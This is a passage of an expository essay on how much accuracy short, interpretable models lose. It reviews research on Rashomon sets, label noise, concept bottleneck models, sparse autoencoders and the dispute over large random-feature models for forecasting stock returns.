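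The models reach similar scores but rely on different features. To see how much a model relied on a feature, the team scrambled that feature's values and measured how much the model's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, went up. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the two-layer additive model by only 1%. Of the three features the team compared, logistic regression relied most on the share of revolving credit in use, which made no difference to the additive model. A short list of factors taken from one of these models could therefore differ from a list taken from an equally accurate model.

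Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, had told Breiman something similar in 2001. On his data, all models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this result an exception, while Rudin calls it the norm. Hoadley's scorecards were much simpler than the network, but they had about thirty items, three times as many as a readable explanation.

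### Why a large set of good models may contain a simple one

Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit equally well, after a film that gives four accounts of the same murder. In 2022, Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, used this effect to explain why simple models so often do well. They define the Rashomon set as

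$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ is the loss of model *f* on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest loss and *θ* is a tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of cases and *θ* is five percentage points, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set. If 3 of 1,000 trees qualify, the ratio is 0.3%.

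Their main argument is that the larger the Rashomon set, the more simple models it must contain. It works like an argument about bus stops. Suppose every address in a city has a stop within 200 metres. Then any district with room for a circle of radius 200 metres contains at least one stop, and a district with room for four separate circles contains at least four. The city corresponds to the class of all models, the stops to the simple models, and the district to the Rashomon set. The distance between two models is how much their predictions differ, and models that are close together have similar losses.

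Semenova and colleagues prove this, but they assume that every good complex model has a simple model near it. They support the assumption with results from approximation theory, for example that decision trees can closely approximate smooth functions. The assumption can fail badly for models with ten predictors. In the thousand-predictor example, no ten-predictor model comes close to the best one.

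Another theorem in the same paper treats the simple models as a random sample of all models, which the researchers admit is artificial. If 0.0053% of all models are good and 100,000 are simple, about five of the simple ones should be good, and the chance that none is good is about 0.5%. On real data, the researchers measured shares of good models far smaller than 0.0053%.

They used 38 public datasets, most with 15 to 25 features, and ran five methods on each, from logistic regression to boosted trees. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data and counted those within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The largest ratios were about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. At that ratio, the random-sample theorem would need about 2 × 10³⁹ simple models to give the same assurance, so it offers little support in practice.

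In the experiment, whenever the ratio was large by the standard of these datasets, the five methods were within about five points of each other in accuracy and did about as well on new cases as on the training data. When the ratio was small, the methods sometimes tied and sometimes differed widely. A tie between several methods is therefore an easy-to-check hint that a simple model may do well, but it isn't proof. Five points is also a generous margin. It would count the random forest as tied with the best model in the credit table, although the forest's AUC is 0.757 and the best model's is 0.806.

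### How noise could lead to simpler models

In April 2026 Rudin made the same case in a keynote speech to analysts, and INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) summarizes her conclusion as "noise induces simplicity". The reasoning comes from a 2023 paper. Semenova, Chen and colleagues, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a chain of steps from noisy outcomes to simple models. They prove some of the links and support others with experiments:

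| Link in the chain | Proof | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels make a model's loss vary more from case to case | Yes, for several kinds of noise | – |
| More variation widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data | Only that an upper limit on the gap rises | The gap grew on four datasets as the team added noise |
| The analyst notices the gap and switches to simpler models | None, since this depends on the analyst | Cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
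| Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class | For decision trees, under assumptions about the features and leaves | True on 19 datasets |
| The simpler class contains an even simpler good model | Only if simple models lie close to complex ones | Large ratios went with ties between methods on the 38 datasets |

Noisy labels make a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After a random 20% of the labels flip, the model is wrong 26% of the time and the variance rises to 0.19. It then takes more data to tell a good model from one that did well by chance.

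The fourth link gives less support than it seems to, because a larger share of good models in a simpler class doesn't show that the best short model is as accurate as the best long one. The share grows because the total number of models falls faster than the number of good ones. The evidence on accuracy comes from cross-validation, since the analyst switches to the simpler class only if it predicts held-out cases better. This is again the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error, and with more data the more complex class can predict better.

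Noise might also help without any action by the analyst, by making more models roughly equal in accuracy. Semenova and colleagues proved in 2022 that randomly flipping labels cannot shrink the set of truly good models, though it may leave the set unchanged. In the 2023 experiments on 12 datasets, the number of good trees usually grew with noise. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments".

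In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated how much simpler the best model becomes. They consider a learner that minimizes its error rate *L* plus a penalty *λR*, where *R* measures complexity, such as the number of leaves on a tree. Suppose a share *ρ* of the labels flips at random. Each flip turns a correct prediction into an error or an error into a correct prediction, so a model's error rate becomes (1 − 2*ρ*)*L* + *ρ*. On average the learner now minimizes

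$$(1-2\rho)L + \rho + \lambda R$$

The *ρ* in the middle is the same for every model and doesn't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2*ρ* gives

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}R$$

Noisy labels therefore have the same effect as a larger penalty on clean labels. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of cases to be worth adding. When a quarter of the labels flip, the leaf has to correct at least 2% of cases, measured on clean labels.

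This simplicity can come with lower accuracy. Boner and colleagues prove that the best model under noise either stays as complex and as accurate as before, or becomes simpler and less accurate on clean labels. By the same formula, flipping a quarter of the labels halves every difference in accuracy, so two models whose error rates are four points apart on clean labels are only two points apart on noisy ones. Simple models look better under noise partly because noise brings all the scores closer together.

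In the team's experiments on reoffending and credit data, the best trees had fewer leaves as the researchers flipped more of the labels, up to 30%, but accuracy on the cleaner test cases stayed very stable. The mathematics describes an average over many random sets of flips, which the researchers approximated by combining 250 noisy copies of each dataset. A single small dataset may behave differently. The formula also doesn't carry over directly when some kinds of cases have noisier labels than others, as real data usually does.

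### What the general benchmarks compare

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned the models extensively with cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability. This is good evidence against the belief that only a black box can be accurate. It doesn't show that an additive model never loses accuracy, and an additive model need not be short. Its prediction has the form

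$$\hat y = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

where *b* is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature. Anyone can look at the curve for age and see how the prediction changes with age. With 23 features there are 23 curves to look at, and with 18,000 genetic variants there are 18,000. An additive model that uses every feature is readable curve by curve, but it isn't sparse and nobody could take in a large one as a whole. The 11-feature model for the credit data is much shorter because the method that built it also removes features.

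*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real datasets. It includes no black-box models, so it can't show whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes, but it does show how much accuracy simpler models lose compared with other interpretable models.

The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities best. Linear models were near the bottom. The lasso predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression while using fewer terms. Adding squares and products of features made the lasso more accurate but its formula much longer. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead, one simple method (naive Bayes) was clearly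 behind, and the other methods had no stable order.

Optimized sparse trees were only slightly less accurate than ordinary decision trees and had far fewer nodes, though they took about a hundred times as long to train. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but compared less well with other methods on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short, and longer training didn't help. The researchers suspect that their rule for choosing a formula penalized length too heavily for the formula to capture finer patterns. If so, the penalty improved predictions on small datasets but made them worse on large ones.

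### A test with short integer scores

RiskSLIM, which Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, builds points scores from data. It looks for small whole-number weights that fit the outcomes well and adds a penalty for each item in the score. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) compared it with logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. For eight of the nine datasets, the figures below are averages over ten test samples.

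| Task | RiskSLIM AUC | Items in score | Logistic regression AUC | Predictors used | XGBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.996 | 5.2 | 0.990 | 6.0 | 1.000 |
| Malignant breast tumour | 0.990 | 3.8 | 0.995 | 9.0 | 0.992 |
| Malignant mass on a mammogram | 0.848 | 5.9 | 0.851 | 11.0 | 0.845 |
| Serious loan delinquency | 0.814 | 4 | 0.842 | 8 | 0.839 |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | 0.500 | 0 | 0.684 | 3.0 | 0.666 |
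| Heart disease | 0.853 | 20.2 | 0.870 | 24.9 | 0.892 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.881 | 23.0 | 0.891 | 32.0 | 0.894 |
| Spam email | 0.969 | 35.5 | 0.959 | 57.0 | 0.987 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 1.000 | 44.5 | 1.000 | 39.2 | 1.000 |

Chi and Birbil didn't cap the number of items, so only some of the scores are short enough to be readable. Three of the short ones, for bankruptcy, breast tumours and mammograms, have four to six items and lose almost no accuracy, with AUCs within 0.005 of the best in their row.

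RiskSLIM clearly loses on loan delinquency, and on survival after surgery it drops all three predictors, so its predictions are no better than chance. But good short models existed in both cases. Chi and Birbil's integer-score method reached 0.841 on the loans with four items, practically the same as logistic regression with eight. On the surgery data it reached 0.662 with two or three items, close to XGBoost. RiskSLIM's losses there come from how it chose a score, not from brevity. Finding the best integer score is computationally hard, and on several datasets the integer methods reached their ten-minute limit without proving that they had found it.

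On the heart disease data, the lasso had the highest AUC of any method, 0.897, with 11 predictors, so this result does not clearly count against short models. The results there also varied a lot between test samples. On the spam data, by contrast, XGBoost was well ahead of every linear method, including a lasso model with about 51 predictors, so a longer list of words would probably not have closed the gap. XGBoost can use combinations of words, which a simple sum of points cannot. On the mushroom data, an older integer method called SLIM also ranked every case correctly, but with about nine items instead of RiskSLIM's 44.5.

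This comparison supports Rudin on problems with a modest number of features. The mushroom dataset had the most candidate features, at 113, so the comparison provides little evidence about choosing ten features from thousands.

### Two conclusions from the same noise

Rudin argues from noise in the data that simple models are good enough. Economists who favour dense models also start from noise, but Shen and Xiu, who found that ridge beats the lasso when signals are weak, conclude that selecting predictors fails. A result from Boner and colleagues helps explain how both can be right.

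Rudin's group shows that noise weakens the best features most. Suppose that one feature alone has an AUC of 0.9 and another has 0.7, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. After a quarter of the labels flip, the AUCs fall to about 0.7 and 0.6, and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. If a "good" feature is one within 0.15 of the best, there are now two good features instead of one. Rudin's group takes this to mean that there are more ways to build a model about as good as the best, and that some of these models will be short. But the smaller gap also makes it harder to select the right feature.

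The effect of noise on a model also depends on how the analyst measures simplicity. In the formula with *λ*/(1 − 2*ρ*), *R* can be any measure of complexity. If *R* counts predictors, more noise tends to leave fewer of them, but if *R* is the sum of squared weights, as in ridge regression, more noise shrinks the weights without removing any. In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues prove that noise in the features raises the Rashomon ratio even for ridge regression. Noise is therefore a reason to restrain a model, but not in itself a reason to choose deleting predictors over shrinking their weights, or the reverse.

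That depends on whether a few predictors contain most of the signal. Imagine a hundred measurements that all reflect one underlying trait, such as a borrower's financial strain. Each measurement equals the trait plus an independent error with the same variance, and the trait explains half the variance in the outcome. The average of *k* measurements then gives

$$R^2 = 0.5 \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

Any ten of the measurements reach 0.45, and all hundred reach 0.495. It doesn't matter that no method could pick out the "right" ten, because the measurements repeat one another. In the thousand-predictor example, each predictor contains information that the others lack, so leaving most of them out loses most of the signal.

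The credit data look more like the hundred measurements, since models that rely on different features get similar scores. A tie alone can't prove this likeness, because a gap in accuracy may appear only with more data. Comparing a short model with a well-tuned dense one on increasingly large samples would be more informative.

The tables in these benchmarks probably favour short models, because people had already chosen many of the columns. Lenders record missed payments and doctors record the features of a tumour because they expect them to matter, and one of the 23 credit features is already an estimate of risk. Rudin may well be right about most tables of this kind. Genetic data and stock returns are also tabular and noisy, but they can have thousands of candidate predictors that nobody has narrowed down. If simple and complex models are equally accurate on 23 columns, that is weak evidence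 about how much accuracy a ten-factor model would lose on such data.

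## The view that the cost depends on which features an explanation may name

The outside risk estimate in the credit data condenses other facts about the borrower into one number, so a model that may use it needs fewer terms than one that must start from the separate facts. A third view of how short explanations affect accuracy generalizes from cases like this. It holds that sparsity is a property of a description, not of the world, so a limit of ten named factors may reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on what may count as a factor.

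Suppose the risk of an illness depends only on whether a person is 50 or older, and a survey covers ages 18 to 87. Analysts often give each year of age its own yes-or-no column and leave out one year as the baseline. With 18 as the baseline, the model needs 38 nonzero weights, one for each age from 50 to 87. With 87 as the baseline, it needs 32. If the analyst adds a column for "50 or older", one weight is enough to make the same predictions as either of those models.

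*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) uses a similar age example and then considers rotations, which replace the predictors with the same number of weighted sums of them. For any linear model, one rotation leaves a single nonzero weight and another makes all the weights equal. For a random rotation of 50 predictors, the chance that the model is even approximately sparse is on the order of 10⁻²¹. Rotation doesn't change ridge's predictions, because ridge penalizes the sum of squared weights, which stays the same. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which changes, so its predictions depend on how the analyst expressed the predictors.

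Economists had used the lasso to choose control variables for a study of whether legal abortion reduced crime in US states. Kolesár and his co-authors changed the zero point of each control before computing its powers, which makes no difference to ordinary regression. The estimated effect on violent crime then ranged from −0.24 to 0.11, with standard errors of about 0.1. These are estimates of a causal effect, so they don't measure any loss of predictive accuracy, but they show that a search for a short list of variables can reach a different answer when someone rewrites the same data.

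### A thousand indicators of one hidden factor

Suppose one hidden factor, such as the state of the economy, drives a thousand published indicators. The factor has a variance of 1 and explains half the variance in the outcome. Each indicator equals the factor plus an independent error with a variance of 100, so a single indicator is nearly useless. Averaging *k* indicators cuts the error variance to 100/*k*, and a forecast from the average has

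$$R^2 = 0.5 \times \frac{k}{k+100}$$

The best linear forecast explains 0.045 of the outcome's variance with ten indicators, 0.25 with a hundred and 0.455 with all thousand. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the forecast from all thousand gives each indicator the same weight, about 0.00064. Written in terms of individual indicators, it has a thousand terms, the most possible. It has only one term if the explanation may name the average of the indicators, because the forecast equals 0.64 times that average.

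Liao, Ma and colleagues, in *Does Noise Hurt Economic Forecasts?*, prove that economic data driven by a few hidden factors generally call for a dense model. They assume that

$$y_t = \rho' f_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_{i,t} = \lambda_i' f_t + u_{i,t}$$

where $f_t$ contains the factors at time *t*, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly predictor *i* responds to them, and $u_{i,t}$ is that predictor's own error. The best weights on the predictors are then

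$$\beta = \Sigma_u^{-1}\Lambda\left(\Sigma_f^{-1} + \Lambda'\Sigma_u^{-1}\Lambda\right)^{-1}\rho$$

Here $\Lambda$ stacks all the $\lambda_i$, and $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_f$ are the covariance matrices of the errors and the factors. In the example above, the formula gives every predictor a weight of *ρ*/(100 + 1,000), with *ρ* = 0.707.

According to the theorem, as more predictors respond to the factors, the sum of the squared weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/*ψ*, where *ψ* is the combined strength of the factors across all the predictors. No predictor therefore keeps a large weight. The forecast also gets closer to one based on the factors themselves, and the extra error shrinks at the same rate. In the example, the forecast's R² is 0.045 below the factor's own, and with 10,000 indicators the gap would be only 0.005.

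A short list can be accurate even when the best model is dense. In the earlier example of a hundred measurements of financial strain, each measurement followed the hidden trait so closely that any ten did almost as well as all hundred. The theorem covers both this case and cases where a short list is inaccurate. How much accuracy a list of ten loses depends on how closely each measurement follows the hidden trait.

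How well "the average of the indicators" predicts also depends on the data. If half the indicators respond to the factor three times as strongly as the rest, with the average response unchanged, the best weights also differ threefold, but the plain average still reaches an R² of 0.455, compared with 0.463 for the best weights. If half the indicators instead rise with the factor and half fall equally strongly, the average cancels the factor out and R² drops to zero. The analyst then has to reverse 500 indicators before averaging, and a reader needs to know which ones.

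### Learning the features first

If a few hidden factors drive the data, an analyst can estimate them and then choose a short list from a richer set of features. *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?* (2022) tests this approach on 134 monthly series about the US economy. A model that combined estimated factors with a few selected variables forecast better than either factors or a sparse model alone. The paper also tests whether each simpler model was adequate for housing starts in the Northeast and the five-year Treasury rate, each over two periods. Factors alone failed all four tests, and the sparse model failed three. The approach needs good estimates of the factors, but Liao and colleagues warn that the usual method estimates them poorly when only a small share of the predictors respond to them.

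The need for better features is more obvious with images, because a list of ten pixels wouldn't explain a decision to a reader. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether named concepts are present in an image, then combines those predictions with a simple formula to reach a decision. In one such model, modems and radios share concepts about ports and antennas, while indicator lights are evidence for a modem and control knobs for a radio.

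That model comes from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Earlier designers mostly chose the concepts in advance, and their models were often much less accurate than black boxes. The team instead takes the concepts from a black box that has already learned the task. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each feature based on images that do and don't activate it, then marks the named concept as present or absent in about a thousand images. A new layer learns to predict those marks, and a penalty much like the lasso's keeps the final formula short.

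The table shows accuracy when about five concepts, on average, make up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

| Task | Black box | About five concepts | Named concepts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 278 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 73 |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 72.2% | 2,648 |

Keeping explanations short lowers accuracy by three to seven percentage points here. Other concept models with equally short explanations reached only 38% to 69% accuracy on the bird dataset, so the choice of concepts made a large difference. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that a sparse formula over a network's raw features performs poorly, and that all but one older design among the sparse concept models it tested did better. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its method matches the accuracy of black-box models on six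 image datasets. On three of them, 27 concepts or fewer reached 90% of the method's own full accuracy.

Learned features can also help with text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a document. Two used logistic regression with the lasso penalty. One of these used more than 930 hand-made features, such as punctuation and parts of speech, and the other used learned features with short descriptions. On texts like those in training, the AUC was 0.82 for the hand-made features, 0.97 for the learned ones and nearly 1.00 for a neural network. On a less familiar test set, the AUCs were 0.78, 0.95 and 0.86, in the same order. The researchers didn't limit the formula to ten features, so this is evidence about better features more than about brevity.

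Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used much shorter explanations in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using 32 learned features such as "uses emojis", of which only about four were active for any pair. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black box trained on the same choices. The 32 features kept 84% of the gain over chance achieved with the underlying dense text representation, which implies an AUC of about 0.705 for that representation. Roughly a third of the gap to the black box therefore comes from reducing the text to 32 features, and the rest is the gap between the dense representation and the black box.

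Sparse features are learned from a language model's internal activity, so they can't contain information that the activity lacks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers built on sparse features did no better than classifiers built directly on that activity. Dugan and colleagues beat a neural network on unfamiliar texts, but they had retrained that network on the task, and it may have fitted its training texts too closely. Good features can reduce the accuracy lost by using a short formula, but this evidence gives no reason to expect them to eliminate the loss.

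### Whether the names are right

If an explanation may name any feature, any model can be explained in one term, its own output. A bank could tell an applicant that it refused the loan because her "risk index" was too high. The predictions would be just as accurate, but she would learn nothing. The view is interesting only if people can understand the features and the names describe them correctly.

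Some concept models come close to this empty explanation by accident. In one earlier method, developers assigned each concept to certain classes and marked it as present only in images of those classes. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model still nearly matched the black box on the birds with only one or two concepts per decision. A concept that appears only on pictures of one species is just another label for that species, a problem researchers call leakage. In De Santis and colleagues' own model, real concepts were more accurate than random words when an explanation used three to five, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more. *Clarity* (2026) also finds that concept models can classify images well while predicting the concepts badly, so high accuracy doesn't show that the named concepts drive the decision.

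Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, measured how much accuracy predictions lose when they use nameable features. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between pairs of answers, and then predicted the choices with 32 features from each of five methods. A feature counted as nameable if another language model, given only its description, could pick the answer that showed more of it significantly better than chance. The method with the most nameable features had 18, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 were nameable. That network also received the question as input and could combine information in more complicated ways, so the need for names doesn't explain the whole gap.

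A name can also pass a test even though it is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the test texts only after "Hello", the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. When the team informally checked a sample of descriptions, about half were practically perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Names may also stop fitting when the data change. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) turns texts into about ten thousand concept measures, selects some with statistical tests and only then names them, because ready-made names usually fit new kinds of text poorly.

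Imperfect descriptions of features can still be informative. Dugan and colleagues gave a language model the list of features behind each "AI-written" verdict and asked it to edit them out of the text. After three rounds, 60% to 100% of the verdicts had changed to "human", depending on the detector and dataset, so the descriptions must have captured much of what the detectors were using.

Another problem is that the features themselves may vary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the same autoencoder, trained twice on the same data, may produce different concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Two auditors could therefore explain the same decision with different features without either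 making a mistake.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the features are more stable than this suggests. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on two text models. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to the largest, which had 131,072 features.

### A short formula can need a long dictionary

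Peng and his co-authors distinguish the size of a dictionary from the number of words needed to describe one situation. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This describes the usual scene in one word instead of two, but a tree alone then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The team proves a general version of this tradeoff. If a dictionary can describe every situation exactly in at most *K* words, and situations are varied enough to use every combination of *K* words, then any smaller dictionary that is also exact needs at least 2*K* words for some situation. The proof relies on technical conditions that real data may not meet, but it shows why shrinking the dictionary can lengthen the explanations.

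A reader therefore has to understand the features a formula names as well as the formula itself. A nurse can measure every item in NEWS2. The object recognition model also explains a typical decision with about five concepts, but it draws them from a dictionary of 2,648. A neural network decides whether each concept is present, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that this step is still a black box. "The average of the thousand indicators" falls between these two cases. A single rule covers all thousand, but a reader still has to know what they are and where to get them.

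How much of the dictionary a reader needs depends on their purpose. To understand why the model called one picture a modem, they need to know what about five concepts mean. Checking that the model never relies on a forbidden concept requires going through all 2,648 and trusting that the names are right.

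## Stock returns: whether thousands of parameters forecast better

A dictionary of 2,648 concepts is hard to check, but every entry has a name. Some finance researchers use far larger sets of features, which have no names because a computer generates them at random. They report that models built on these features forecast stock returns better than short models do, and that adding more features usually helps.

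It is surprising that models with thousands of parameters would forecast stock returns better, because returns depend mostly on news that nobody can foresee. When Giannone and colleagues tested yearly forecasts of the US market, the size of the model made little difference. Quantitative traders have long believed that overcomplicated models do worse because they take in too much noise, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025). The view that larger models do better comes mainly from Bryan Kelly, who works at Yale and at the investment firm AQR, and his co-authors. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counts at least six papers that challenge their findings.

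### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast the monthly return of the US stock market, using data from 1926 to 2020. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) published the final version in the *Journal of Finance*. They started with 15 standard predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the previous month's market return, and turned them into as many as 12,000 *random Fourier features*. To make a pair of these features, a computer draws a random weight for each predictor, adds up the weighted predictors and takes the sine and cosine of the result:

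$$\sin(\gamma\,\omega_i' x_t), \qquad \cos(\gamma\,\omega_i' x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of predictors in month *t*, $\omega_i$ is the list of random weights, and *γ*, which the researchers set to 2, controls how quickly the waves rise and fall. Suppose there are only two predictors, with values of 0.5 and −1, and the computer draws weights of 0.8 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.1, doubling it gives 0.2, and the two features are the sine and cosine of 0.2, which are 0.199 and 0.980. Repeating this 6,000 times with new weights produces 12,000 features.

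The features add no information to the 15 predictors. They are useful because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate almost any smooth curve, so a regression on them can capture curved relationships and combinations of predictors that the analyst did not specify.

To forecast each month, the researchers fitted a regression to the previous 12 months. The regression had up to 12,000 weights and only 12 returns to match, so infinitely many sets of weights matched the returns exactly. A ridge penalty close to zero picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, a method called "ridgeless" regression. The researchers also tried heavier penalties and windows of 60 and 120 months. Their strategy invested in the market in proportion to the forecast and bet against it when the forecast was negative. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random features and averaged the results.

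Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A strategy that earns 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.125. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of 0.43. A strategy could get a good Sharpe ratio just by holding the market all the time, so researchers also fit

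$$r_{\text{strategy}} = \alpha + \beta\, r_{\text{market}} + e$$

and divide *α* by the standard deviation of *e*. This is the information ratio, and it measures what the strategy adds to simply holding the market.

Neither ratio measures accuracy the way R² does. If an analyst multiplies every forecast by ten, the average profit and its standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same, but R² can fall far below zero. Most of the models Kelly and his co-authors tested had a negative R². Their forecasts were often much too large but could still make money if they tended to predict the direction of returns correctly.

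### Why larger models might do better

The researchers also prove a theorem in favour of large models. It assumes that the true relationship involves more features than the model includes, that the features are mixed well enough for every batch to resemble the others, and that the analyst chooses the best ridge penalty. Each added batch of features brings the model closer to the truth, but also adds weights that can barely be estimated from 12 months of data. Under these assumptions, the expected R² and Sharpe ratio on new data still rise with every batch.

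The thousand-predictor example works the same way. With the best shrinkage, ten predictors chosen at random give an R² of 0.0017, 500 give 0.083 and all thousand give 0.167. But the ten predictors with the largest estimates give 0.014, about eight times the R² of the random ten. The theorem is about batches of predictors that resemble one another, so it doesn't rule out a well-chosen short list matching a large model. Kelly and colleagues nonetheless draw the broad conclusion from it that Occam's razor may be "Occam's blunder".

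On the historical data, performance generally rose with the number of features, but it dipped near 12, where the regression has just enough weights to match the 12 returns and its forecasts swing wildly. The largest models had a Sharpe ratio of up to 0.47 and an information ratio of about 0.3. The *t*-statistic of *α* (the estimate divided by its standard error) was between 2.6 and 2.9, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as significant. The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period. Its information ratio was about half as large after 1974 as before.

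The paper also compares the large model with a linear regression on the original 15 predictors. Both models in this table use a heavy ridge penalty.

| Training window | Linear model, Sharpe ratio | Linear model, information ratio | 12,000 features, Sharpe ratio | 12,000 features, information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
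| 120 months | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With 12 months of data, a linear model with 15 weights did about as well as a model with 12,000. But the larger model lost at most 1.2 standard deviations in a month, compared with 2.4 for the linear model, and it earned profits that the linear model's returns don't explain. With longer windows, the larger model also had a higher information ratio, although its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower.

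### How the forecast becomes an average of the last twelve returns

The dividend-price ratio and several of the other predictors barely move within a year, so a regression seems unlikely to learn what they imply about future returns from 12 months of data. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that it doesn't. He analyses the ridgeless version and traces its profits to a simple trading rule that the method produces automatically.

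The argument starts from the formula for the forecast. When there are more features than months, ridgeless regression predicts

$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t' Z'(ZZ')^{-1}\, r$$

where $z_t$ contains the current values of the features, *Z* contains their values at the start of each of the 12 training months, and *r* contains the 12 returns. Everything to the left of *r* multiplies out to a list of just 12 numbers. So however many features there are, the forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The weights depend on how closely the current features resemble those of each earlier month.

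With thousands of random Fourier features, the analyst can calculate this resemblance without the features. A known mathematical result shows that, after scaling, multiplying the features of two months together and adding up gives approximately

$$k(x_t, x_s) = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert$ is the distance between the 15 predictors in the two months. With *γ* = 2, two months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61. At a distance of 1 the similarity is 0.14, and at 2 it is 0.0003. The 12,000 random waves amount to a way of measuring how much the 15 predictors have changed. Kelly and his co-authors also rescaled their features within each window, and Nagel found that a small adjustment to the formula accounts for this. The adjusted formula's weights on the most recent return have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the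 full regression.

Because most of the predictors change slowly, the most similar month in a 12-month window is usually the latest one. The latest return therefore tends to get the largest weight, and the weights decline for earlier months. Investing more after recent gains is called momentum.

The size of the weights also changes over time. When the predictors are volatile, even neighbouring months have very different predictor values, so all the similarities are low and the strategy takes smaller positions. In calm periods it takes larger ones. It does this whether or not doing so improved returns in the training data, which could explain how the strategy reduced its positions before recessions without having learned to predict them.

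Nagel then wrote down a rule with the same two properties:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma_x^2} \sum_{k=1}^{12} \frac{13-k}{78}\, r_{t+1-k}$$

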